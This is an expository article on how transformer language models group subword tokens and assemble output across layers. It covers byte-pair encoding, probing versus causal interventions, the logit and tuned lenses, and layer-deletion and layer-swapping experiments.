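# How transformer language models group tokens and assemble output, layer by layer

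## Tokens, layers and the problem of grouping

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs one further token at a time. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary, and each may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A transformer, which is a stack of layers with the same design, turns the input into the output. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Rare words, most names and all set phrases take up several tokens each, so to make sense of a text, a model has to treat some neighbouring tokens as a single unit, called a token group. There is a good deal of evidence that models form such groups and later take them apart. It is harder to establish which layers do this, and whether the network depends on the groups that researchers find inside it.

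### How text becomes tokens

The tokenizer is a separate program, fixed before the network is trained. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from a data compression method. Translation systems then had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words poorly. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

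Their demonstration uses a corpus of four words: *low* (five times), *lower* (twice), *newest* (six times) and *widest* (three times). The pair e and s occurs nine times, and no pair occurs more often, so the first merge creates `es`. The next two merges add the t and an end-of-word mark. Then l and o, which occur together seven times, merge into `lo`, and `lo` and w merge into `low`. After ten merges, *newest* is a single symbol, while *lower* is still `low`, `e`, `r` and *widest* is `wi`, `d`, `est`. The word *lowest*, which is not in the corpus, is split into `low` and `est`. The method is attractive because a finite vocabulary covers words that nobody listed in advance.

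The number of merges sets the size of the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its tokenizer splits every number into single digits (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). *AdaptBPE* (2026) lists vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 250,880 for the multilingual model BLOOM. The method is still widely used, according to the mathematical exposition *Large Language Models* (2026).

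The procedure does not use meaning. In the toy corpus, `est` happens to be an English suffix, but `wi` has no meaning. Sennrich and his co-authors did hope for meaningful pieces. Of the 100 rare German words they examined, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and a translator could work out most of the 100 from their parts. But they conceded in a footnote that the method also produces splits whose parts mean nothing separately.

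Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, report that Llama 2's tokenizer splits *northeastern* into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, where the underscore stands for a preceding space. All four are subwords, tokens that are only part of a word. None of them is *north* or *east*, and two, *he* and *astern*, are English words with unrelated meanings. The split can also depend on capitalization, as with *Hawaii*, which is two tokens with a capital H and four without. A larger vocabulary would remove some of these oddities, but the model would still need to group tokens, because *break a leg* and *Neil Young* consist of whole words and still do not mean what their parts mean.

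### One position in a transformer

Suppose that a text ends in *northeastern*, and consider the position of its last token, `astern`. The description of the transformer that most of this research relies on comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The network first looks up the token in a table, the embedding, which supplies a vector. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the place in the sequence, so that, in the notation of Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, the starting value at position i is xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ. (Llama 2 brings in position inside the attention step instead.)

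This vector is the start of the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state, and it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that the layers up to that point have contributed. Each layer makes two contributions. Attention moves information between positions. For position i, each of several attention heads assigns a weight αᵢⱼ to every position j up to and including i, with the weights summing to one, and forms the weighted sum

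Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, for all j ≤ i,

in which vⱼ is a vector that the head extracts from the stream at position j. A further matrix maps the result into the stream at position i. The MLP, a feed-forward network, then transforms each position separately. After the last layer the unembedding, a final matrix, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

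A network with no layers between its embedding and unembedding can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that *Obama* often follows *Barack*. At our position, it could use only `astern` to predict the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that even in a full model, the stream at each position starts out holding little beyond which token is there. Attention has to bring any information about `_n`, `ort` and `he` to this position.

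The last token is special because of the condition j ≤ i. At `_n` the network has no access to the three tokens that follow, and thousands of words could begin with a space and an n. Only at `astern` does it have access to all four tokens. The same holds for names. Feucht and her colleagues point out that *Space* could be the beginning of *Space Needle*, *Space Jam* or *Space Station*, so a model cannot safely attach facts about Seattle to it before *Needle* appears. Consistent with this, a classifier in *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) told real words from scrambled ones much better at the last token than at the one before it. However, after `_The`, `_E` and `iff` a model may already have enough information to represent the Eiffel Tower, although this guess can't be confirmed until the last token.

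When producing output, a model can only score tokens in its vocabulary, because the unembedding has one row for each. Llama 2's has no row for *northeastern*, so the model has to write the word in four steps. It gives `_n` a high score, adds it to the text, processes the new position, gives `ort` a high score there, and so on. If the model already represents the whole word internally when it starts writing, it must first convert that representation into a fragment that carries almost no information about the word, and then keep track of which fragment comes next.

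### Where the two terms come from

The names for these two jobs come from *Softmax Linear Units*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret. They changed the non-linear function inside the MLP to x · softmax(x), under which large values suppress small ones. For example, the vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). They trained models of 1 to 64 layers with and without the change, and evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model, looking for one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the evaluators found such a rule for about 35% of neurons with the original function and about 60% with the new one. In the 64-layer model the gain was much smaller, from 33% to 42%.

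With more legible neurons to study, the team informally explored the larger models and noticed that the neurons' roles varied with depth. Many early-layer neurons responded to the ends of multi-token words. One fired on `ing` when it followed `Trend`. Others responded to the word *die* in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, but not in English. Middle-layer neurons tended to respond to more abstract features, such as numbers that count people rather than things. Some late-layer neurons raised the score of the next fragment of a partly written word. The team called the early process "de-tokenization" and the late one "re-tokenization".

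The discoverers described this observation as very preliminary. They had selected the examples by hand, from models with an unusual activation function. Their quick inspections relied on the inputs that activated a neuron most, and in a note added after publication they wrote that they had become more pessimistic about what such inputs reveal. The idea still spread, partly because others were finding similar things. Kamoda and her co-authors list two 2023 studies among the follow-ups. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers on MLP activity and found neurons for compound words, while Geva and colleagues described early layers building up a representation of *Beats Music*, though they did not use the new term. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) then proposed four stages of processing, with detokenization as the first. Detokenization, now written without a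 hyphen, now means combining subwords into a representation of the whole word or name, mostly in early layers. Retokenization, which has also lost its hyphen, means converting an internal representation back into tokens in late layers.

### Decodable, computed, used

The claim that a model groups *northeastern* in layer 5 could mean three things. It could mean that the word is decodable there, so that an observer who sees only the hidden state at `astern` after layer 5 can tell what the word is. It could mean that layer 5 computes the group and that the word was not yet there one layer earlier. Or it could mean that later layers use the group and would produce something else without it. Decodability is by far the easiest of these to show, but it doesn't establish that layer 5 computes the group or that later layers use it.

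Information that can be decoded from a layer may have been computed in an earlier one. Elhage, Nanda and their colleagues noted in 2021 that information a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer actively deletes it, so a representation that layer 3 writes may be readable in both layer 4 and layer 14. The computing may also happen in the probe, the small classifier that researchers usually train to predict a property from hidden states. If the hidden state contains the four fragments of *northeastern* uncombined, a powerful enough probe can learn to combine them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, a control task in which researchers assign random labels to word types and check how well the probe learns them. If a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, its success on real ones is weak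 evidence. Researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) avoids the dispute by reporting results for both linear and MLP probes.

To test claims about what a model computes or what information it uses, researchers need to intervene on its internals. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and see what changes. In ablation, they remove or zero out part of the model and see what depends on it.

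A toy case shows most clearly why this matters. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on sequences of nested brackets. In the string ([{}]), the nesting depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the correct closing bracket always matches the most recent bracket still open. Probes could decode both the depth and the distance between brackets. Yet removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions barely reduced it. Blocking the single attention link from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. In patching experiments, restoring correct values after the second layer's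 attention fully repaired the damage, while restoring them before it had no effect. The model therefore used the match between brackets, computed by the second layer's attention, rather than the depth that probes could decode.

However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors from which attention computes its weights, they found that depth and distance helped direct attention. If removing a direction in one place has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information anywhere. The models were also tiny, and their task depended on finding one matching token.

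A larger model shows the same gap in a milder form. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many features, few of which are active at once. The study ranked the features by how closely they line up with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings, though this is well above chance. Removing 16 features common to both lists flipped 13% of the answers, while removing 16 from the probe's list alone flipped 6% and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The probe therefore picked up some information that affected the answer, but most of what it picked up had little effect.

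A poor probe result also does not show that a layer is doing nothing for the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents positions in the middle layers of object-counting vision transformers where probes recover little about the count, but patching still changes the model's answer.

### Layer numbers and two measures

Papers number layers differently, so "layer 5" does not always mean the same layer. For Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues number the embedding −1, the 32 layers 0 to 31, and the final output 32, so their layer 5 is the sixth layer. The bracket study also counts from zero, so "layer 1" is the second and last layer of its two-layer model. Other papers count from one. Being off by one hardly matters in the middle of a deep model, but it does matter when an effect is confined to two or three early layers.

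To compare models, researchers often give a layer's relative depth, which is its number as a fraction of the total. The GPT-2 models in the study by Lad and colleagues have between 12 and 48 layers, so layer 6 is halfway through the smallest and an eighth of the way through the largest. This comparison rests on the assumption that a process takes proportionally more layers in a deeper model. If combining subwords took three layers in every model, it would seem to happen earlier in deeper models.

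Two measures recur in this literature. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. Kaplan and colleagues use it to compare hidden states with input embeddings. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q. It is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Lad and colleagues compute it between the next-token predictions of an altered model and those of the intact one. Tiwari and colleagues report both measures. Their autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden states had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, and removing the features common to both rankings shifted the next-token distribution by an average of 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).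 Although that shift was small, the removal reversed more than a tenth of the answers, so a low average divergence does not guarantee that a model's choices have stayed the same.

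## Reading each layer through the output vocabulary

A probe needs labelled examples, but a transformer already contains a matrix, the unembedding, that converts the final hidden state into a score for each token. Researchers can also apply this matrix to hidden states from the middle of the network and see which tokens score highest. A lens is any method that translates hidden states into ranked tokens in this way. Much of the common picture of a model that starts with a rough guess and improves it layer by layer comes from lenses. This picture is least reliable in the early layers, where detokenization would happen, because training never requires the unembedding to produce meaningful scores from an early hidden state.

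### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. A logit is a token's raw score before conversion into a probability. To use the lens, a researcher runs the model on a text and saves the hidden state h at one position after layer ℓ. The saved vector then goes through the normalization that the model applies just before its unembedding, which rescales it to a standard size. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the scores:

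LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) W_U.

In the largest GPT-2, h_ℓ is a list of 1,600 numbers, which the lens turns into 50,257 token scores. In this literature, a layer's "guess" is the token with the highest score.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set this formula beside the model's real output, which is

Norm(h_ℓ + Σ F_k) W_U, with the sum over all layers k after ℓ,

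where F_k is what layer k adds to the residual stream. The logit lens leaves out the sum, so it gives the output that the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

As nostalgebraist pointed out, the lens would produce nonsense on a network that performed exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated its vectors at every layer. Such rotations are unlikely because layers only add to the stream and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Still, the example shows that a layer may hold plenty of information even when the lens can't read it.

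The usual display is a grid with one column for each position and one row for each layer. The original post shows one for part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, with the input tokens along the bottom and the actual next tokens along the top. Each cell contains the top token at that position and layer, and its colour shows the token's score. An outline marks cells where the top token matches the model's final choice.

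In the column for the fragment `aut`, from the phrase "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model", the top token partway up is `oreceptor`, which would make *autoreceptor*. Higher up it changes to `oregressive`, the correct continuation. In the column for *175*, the lens gives *million* at some intermediate layers, but the model's final prediction is a comma, and the actual next word is *billion*. After *an*, the early candidates include *enormous* and *massive*, which fit the context but don't match the actual text.

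The column for `aut` lists candidates for the next token rather than describing `aut` itself, which limits what the grid can show about grouping. It can show a model finishing a partly written word. But at the last token of *northeastern*, it would list candidates for the following word, and *northeastern* could never appear because it is not a single token. A model could combine the four fragments perfectly in layer 3 and the grid would not show it.

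The post describes a general trend from nonsense to words of roughly the right type to better guesses, though some of these phases may be missing. The top token often settles well before the last layer. Surprisingly, the hidden states hardly ever looked like the input tokens, even after a single layer. In one example, however, GPT-2 read a text in which the words "when people say plasma" occur twice. It correctly predicted the second *plasma*, but the word reached the top rank only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the first *plasma*, and when nostalgebraist plotted the rank of the input token, *plasma* remained very well preserved at its first occurrence. Low-ranked information can therefore matter. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a visual tool for non-experts, warns that, conversely, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

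### The tuned lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and much worse on several other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The rapid disappearance of the input that nostalgebraist saw with the lens in GPT-2 is therefore not a general property of transformers.

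The lens's outputs can be systematically biased even when they are readable. Belrose and her co-authors averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions and compared them with the model's average output probabilities. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the same measure between the outputs of a small and a very large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

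They identified two causes. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so leaving out their contributions shifts every prediction in the same direction. The coordinates also drift, in that hidden states from distant layers vary along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both with a separate linear correction for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

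The matrix A_ℓ translates from the coordinates of layer ℓ to those of the final layer. The constant vector b_ℓ approximates the average contribution of the missing layers. Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final predictions and the lens's, and leaves the model unchanged. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, training does not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. Fitting A_ℓ and b_ℓ for every layer takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

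*Darkness Visible* (2026) has a comparison for a 12-layer model, measured on 204,800 tokens. It gives the share of positions at which the top token is the correct next one:

| Hidden state after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Under both lenses, most of the improvement comes in the second half of the network. There are exceptions, such as *Lincoln*, which was already the top token after *Abraham* in the first layer. In a sentence about the speed of light, *second* became the top token only in the last layer.

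The tuned lens could make better predictions while relying on different information than the model does. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that affected the lens most, erased them one at a time, and measured the change in the model's own output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. In a second experiment, on Pythia 160M, they replaced part of the hidden state and checked whether the lens's output and the model's output moved in the same direction. The agreement was weaker in earlier layers, so the causal evidence is weakest where detokenization is supposed to take place.

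### Which tools researchers use now

Researchers still use the logit lens routinely, but the tuned lens has become less popular. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, found that the tuned lens gave no useful signal beyond the logit lens and the study's own Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to a hidden state affect later output. The study still describes the logit lens as very useful in practice. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes that he would rather use the Jacobian lens than the logit lens, because the Jacobian lens takes little compute to fit. The public website Neuronpedia offers an interface for using the Jacobian lens on open models. The tuned lens remains the best of the three at predicting the model's final output from an earlier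 layer, the task its inventors trained it for.

The grid is still in use after all these changes. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that draws one for any prompt. Users can colour the cells by probability or by how spread out the distribution is, and can look separately at what attention or the MLP added. In the paper's example, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was asked to reverse the digits 13843234 and wrote 43234381, with the 8 and one 3 swapped. The hidden states at the point of the error led to the wrong 3, but the output of the MLP in the fourth-from-last layer, decoded separately, contained the missing 8. When the researchers inserted the vector for 8 into the hidden state, the model wrote 432348313, which has the two digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end.

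InTraVisTo also lets the user choose the matrix that does the decoding. In GPT-2 the embedding and the unembedding share the same numbers. In Llama and Mistral they differ, and Brunello and his co-authors report that early layers are much more readable through the input embedding and late layers through the output matrix. By default their tool blends the two according to depth:

W^(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) W_in + (ℓ/L) W_out,

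where L is the number of layers and W_in is the embedding matrix, transposed so that it can decode. An early hidden state may thus resemble an input word through one matrix and something quite different through the other. The choice of dictionary partly determines what an early layer appears to contain.

### Early guesses and how often they change

The most detailed lens-based study of depth is *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025). They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using correction matrices that the lens's inventors had already trained. They gave the models English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and sorted each model's vocabulary into four groups by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up 23–25% of the text, the next 90 make up 16–20%, the next 900 make up 16–21%, and tens of thousands of rarer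 tokens make up the rest.

In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% for the model's final predictions. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were about 57% and 30%. Tokens outside the thousand most common ranked first for about 10% of the passages in early layers, and this share roughly quadrupled by the end. The other two models followed a similar pattern.

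Later layers replaced most of these early tokens. When one of the ten most common tokens ranked first after Pythia's first layer, the final prediction was different in almost 80% of cases. When the early token was outside the hundred most common, the final prediction was different almost every time. Gupta and colleagues report that later layers replace roughly 60–80% of early guesses overall, though they give the figure as more than 80% in their introduction. They call the pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that early layers lack context and rely on word frequencies, and that deeper layers replace these guesses as attention gathers information.

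They then measured the layer at which the model's eventual choice first reaches the top of the list, which varied by type of word. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as *the* reached the top around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation also got there early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. The main figures show the first time a token reaches the top, even if it later drops back.

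For facts, the study used MQuAKE, a collection of questions with short answers, and kept only the cases the model got right. Single-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. The first token of a multi-token answer took until about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token arrived around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. So after the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in", *New* would emerge in a much later layer than *City* does once *New York* is in the text.

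The last set of tasks allowed only a few answers, such as the letters A to D for an exam question or *positive* and *negative* for the mood of a sentence. Each prompt included four solved examples. The permitted answers rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and their order kept changing in the second half. On exam questions, Pythia's top-ranked letter changed between layers and was somewhat more often A in the middle layers and C or D later. On the mood task, *positive* ranked first on average until the final layer.

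The researchers also used activation patching to locate the change between the two phases. They compared this location with a transition layer, defined as the first layer at which only permitted answers occupy the top ranks. The two matched in three of the models but not in Llama 3 8B. In that model, the lens gave a high rank to *neutral*, which was not a permitted answer, and on exam questions it sometimes gave one of the letters in lower case. The model seems to have narrowed down the answers earlier than a search for the exact tokens would suggest.

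### Guesses by the model or products of the lens

The frequent tokens in early layers may be an artifact of the lens. A lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, so some token always comes first, even if the vector contains no prediction. In that case, the top token may depend on the lens. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis with the logit lens, the result reversed, and most early top tokens came from the rarest group. They attribute this to the logit lens's known failure on early layers. If its output there is close to noise, most top tokens will come from the rarest group because that group has tens of thousands of members. This explanation is plausible, but the main finding still depends on the tuned lens.

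The way the tuned lens is trained can also make it favour frequent tokens. Suppose an early hidden state held nothing that the lens could use. The lens's output would then depend only on the constant b_ℓ. The constant output with the lowest average KL divergence from the model's predictions is the average of those predictions, and its top token is a very common one such as *the* or a comma. The lens would therefore show the same pattern whether it could read nothing from the hidden state or the model was making statistical guesses.

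The high rate of replacement doesn't settle the question either. The ten most common tokens together account for about a third of Pythia's final predictions, so a lens that always gave the same one of them would differ from the final prediction at least two thirds of the time. The observed rate of almost 80% is consistent with that. The rarer early tokens were also nearly always replaced. If the first layer were predicting from context, as with *Lincoln* after *Abraham*, we would expect at least the more specific predictions to survive fairly often.

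Gupta and colleagues offered three arguments against this objection. They found that the average probability the tuned lens assigns to each token matches the average at the final layer. This shows that the lens doesn't exaggerate the probability of common tokens overall, but a lens that ignored its input and always gave the average prediction would pass the same test perfectly. They also argue that a bias in training would affect every layer, since all layers have the same training objective, whereas common tokens dominate only the early ones. But a lens would fall back on common tokens only where it could decode little else, which would also be in the early layers.

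Their third argument is the strongest because it rests on an intervention. They trained new lenses in which the word *the* had only a thousandth of its usual influence on the training objective, about as much as a word ranked 101 to 1,000. In Pythia's early layers, *the* was still the second most common top token, far ahead of other words with that much influence, so the result isn't simply due to how often the lens saw *the* in training. However, they reduced the influence of only one word, and similar words such as *a* kept their full weight. A correction shared by the entire vocabulary may raise such words together. A more direct control would be to fit a lens that has only the constant b_ℓ and see how much of the early pattern it reproduces.

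Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test similar to this one on a different model. In about the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix A_ℓ had almost no effect. Removing the constant made the lens's output nearly identical to the logit lens's. The paper concludes that the tuned lens's whole advantage in these layers came from the constant, which does not depend on the text. This supports the less interesting explanation, though it may not hold for Pythia or Llama.

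However, the lens may read some real predictions very early, alongside many default answers, at least in a small model. Gupta and colleagues found that *the* makes up about 4–5% of text, so a lens that always gave *the* would be right about that often. In the 12-layer model of *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens did no better than this on the embedding (3.5%), but reached 9.0% after the first layer. The comparison is rough because the texts differ.

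The controls are not enough to show that early layers make guesses. They are compatible with the weaker claim that an early hidden state contains little, apart from how common each token is, that a linear correction can turn into a prediction of the next token. This is consistent with detokenization, because a layer that combines `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern` would look equally uninformative if the lens could read only what comes after the word. To show that the early guesses play a part in the computation, one would have to remove the direction for *the* from an early layer and find that later layers' predictions changed in a way that removing other directions did not cause.

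The same doubt applies to the finding that determiners appear early. If *the* is the default answer, it will already rank first whenever it is also the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that frequency could explain this result, which is why they went on to study facts. The later tokens of a name are rarely among the most common words, so a default answer can't explain why they emerge early.

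The layer numbers for facts may be too early, because a tuned lens learns whatever helps it predict the final output, including what later layers usually compute. Nanda explains that if the current layer contains *basketball*, for example, the lens estimates what the final layer will contain, while the researcher wants to know what the current layer contains. In one of the Anthropic team's examples, the model had to work out *Mars* before it could answer *red*, but the tuned lens gave *red* from layer 38 onward and had *Mars* only at lower ranks. So layer 27, the number for the first token of a three-token answer, is where the lens could first predict that token, and the model may have settled on it later.

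The difference between first and later tokens is probably more robust than the exact layers, since the same kind of lens produced all the figures. However, the averages come from different sets of prompts. Pythia's used 409 for the first token of three and 924 for the third. The early arrival of *City* has two possible explanations. The model may have retrieved *New York City* as one unit while producing *New*, and then only had to write out the remaining tokens. Or it may have retrieved nothing in advance, and *City* may be easy to predict after *New York*. Both would put *City* at the top of the list in an early layer, so a lens alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

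## Removing and reordering whole layers

A lens reads a hidden state without changing the model, so it can't show whether the model needs a given layer. Lad and colleagues tested this by deleting layers and running them in the wrong order. The models usually still worked without any single layer except the first. The June 2025 version of their paper uses this difference between the first layer and the others, along with several other measurements, to support its four-stage account, which starts with detokenization.

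### Deleting one layer or swapping two

To delete a layer, the researchers set its contribution to the residual stream to zero, so the next layer receives the hidden state unchanged. To swap layers 3 and 4, they run the model in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Neither change involves retraining.

The study covers 16 models from five families: four GPT-2 models, four Pythia models, three of Microsoft's Phi models, two versions of Llama 3.2 and three of Qwen 2.5. They range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main deletion and swapping results come from the GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each altered layer, the team ran a million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, through the model and compared its output with the intact model's. They recorded the KL divergence between the two outputs, the share of positions where the top token stayed the same, the loss, and the entropy of the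 predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. They also tested the altered models on three standard benchmarks, with similar results.

The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy when a layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbour. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models' predictions had high entropy rather than settling on one constant token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one of them.

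If layer 21 needed a result that layer 20 had just computed, swapping them should have broken the computation. Swaps had only a mild effect, which fits the iterative inference hypothesis that each layer moves the hidden state a little closer to a good prediction and neighbouring layers do overlapping work. The rival view is that particular components have distinct jobs. A standard example is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

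The swaps in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL suggest that each view fits a different part of the network. Lad and colleagues compared what a displaced MLP added to the stream with what it normally adds, and with what the MLP it replaced normally adds. Before the midpoint, when an MLP ran one place early, its output was closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own usual output. After the midpoint, its output stayed close to its usual output and was nearly at right angles to that of the replaced MLP, as one would expect from specialized layers. The attention results were less consistent, since in the second half the outputs of neighbouring attention layers became nearly unrelated in Pythia but more alike in GPT-2.

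### The case for four stages

To see whether layers fall into groups, the team compared them using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose that 128 texts go through a model and a researcher saves the hidden state at the last token of each after two different layers. The states from the first layer form the rows of a matrix X and those from the second the rows of Y, with the average row subtracted from each. In its simplest form,

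CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if both layers arrange the texts in the same way, so that texts with similar states after one layer also have similar states after the other. It is close to 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. Rotating all the vectors in one layer leaves the value unchanged, so CKA, unlike the logit lens, does not depend on both layers using the same coordinates.

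Lad and colleagues used a version of the similarity measure that corrects for small samples and plotted the similarity between every pair of layers. In several models, including GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the plots show square blocks of mutually similar layers. Neighbouring layers should be similar anyway, since each adds only a little to a shared stream, so the boundaries between blocks are the informative part. Even a sharp boundary shows only that the representation changes there, so the researchers used other measurements to determine what each block does.

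"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?" proposes that after detokenization, the model builds features of meaning (feature engineering), turns them into candidates for the next token (prediction ensembling), and then suppresses unsuitable candidates (residual sharpening).

To look for detokenization, the study measured how much attention each layer gives to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places back. Early layers strongly favoured nearby tokens, and this preference faded with depth. The study also found early attention heads that link the parts of a split word.

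For feature engineering, they trained linear probes on a word-sense task: does *bank* mean the same thing in two sentences, or is one a river bank and the other a bank that somebody robbed? Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The peak is low, however. The plotted accuracies run from a little above 50%, which is chance, to somewhat more than 60%. The logit lens meanwhile gave predictions with high entropy up to about the midpoint, which the authors take to mean that the model has built features but not yet turned them into a prediction. (They also describe the KL divergence from the final output as low in these layers, which conflicts with their later statement that it falls from the midpoint on.)

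Prediction ensembling starts where the entropy and the divergence begin to fall. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common at about the same depth. The authors suggest that many such neurons contribute to the same prediction, which would explain why removing one layer does so little damage here.

In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the MLPs' outputs grow larger. To test residual sharpening, the team ran each layer in a block of five twice, for example in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on. Repeating layers from the second half lowered the entropy of the final predictions, and repeating those at about 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores. Repeating a layer gives more specific evidence than deleting it, because a layer that sharpens predictions should sharpen them more when it runs twice. But entropy fell for blocks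 throughout the second half, so the result doesn't distinguish the fourth stage from the third. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the conference version, renames the last stage "residual calibration" in its abstract and calls the scheme a hypothesis instead of a framework.

They note that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that several stages may occur within one layer. The pattern is an average over many tokens, and individual tokens may take different paths.

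### What the damage says about detokenization

The catastrophic effect of losing the first layer shows that the model depends on that layer, but not that it depends on it for grouping tokens. Lad and colleagues don't actually draw that conclusion. They infer from the damage that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, and they place the joining of words and names immediately after it. Yet their summary table lists extreme sensitivity to deletion as a sign of detokenization. If the first layer mainly prepares single tokens for the rest of the network, their most dramatic result is evidence for something else. (Their statement that this layer is a function of the current token alone can't be literally true either, since it contains attention.)

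*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested layer deletion on tabular foundation models, which make predictions from the rows and columns of a data table. As in language models, most layers could be removed with little effect, but most of the models were highly sensitive to losing the first. Tabular models have no split words to put back together, so a fragile first layer may be common in transformers whatever their input, perhaps because every later layer was trained on what the first one supplies.

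Zeroing a layer also creates states that the later layers never received in training. It removes both the layer's information about the current text and its average contribution, whose absence also biases the logit lens. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues had proposed mean ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its average and so removes only what varies between texts. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation to keep the deletions comparable with the swaps, so some of the damage could come from the missing average. The very uncertain predictions are what one would expect from a network given unfamiliar input.

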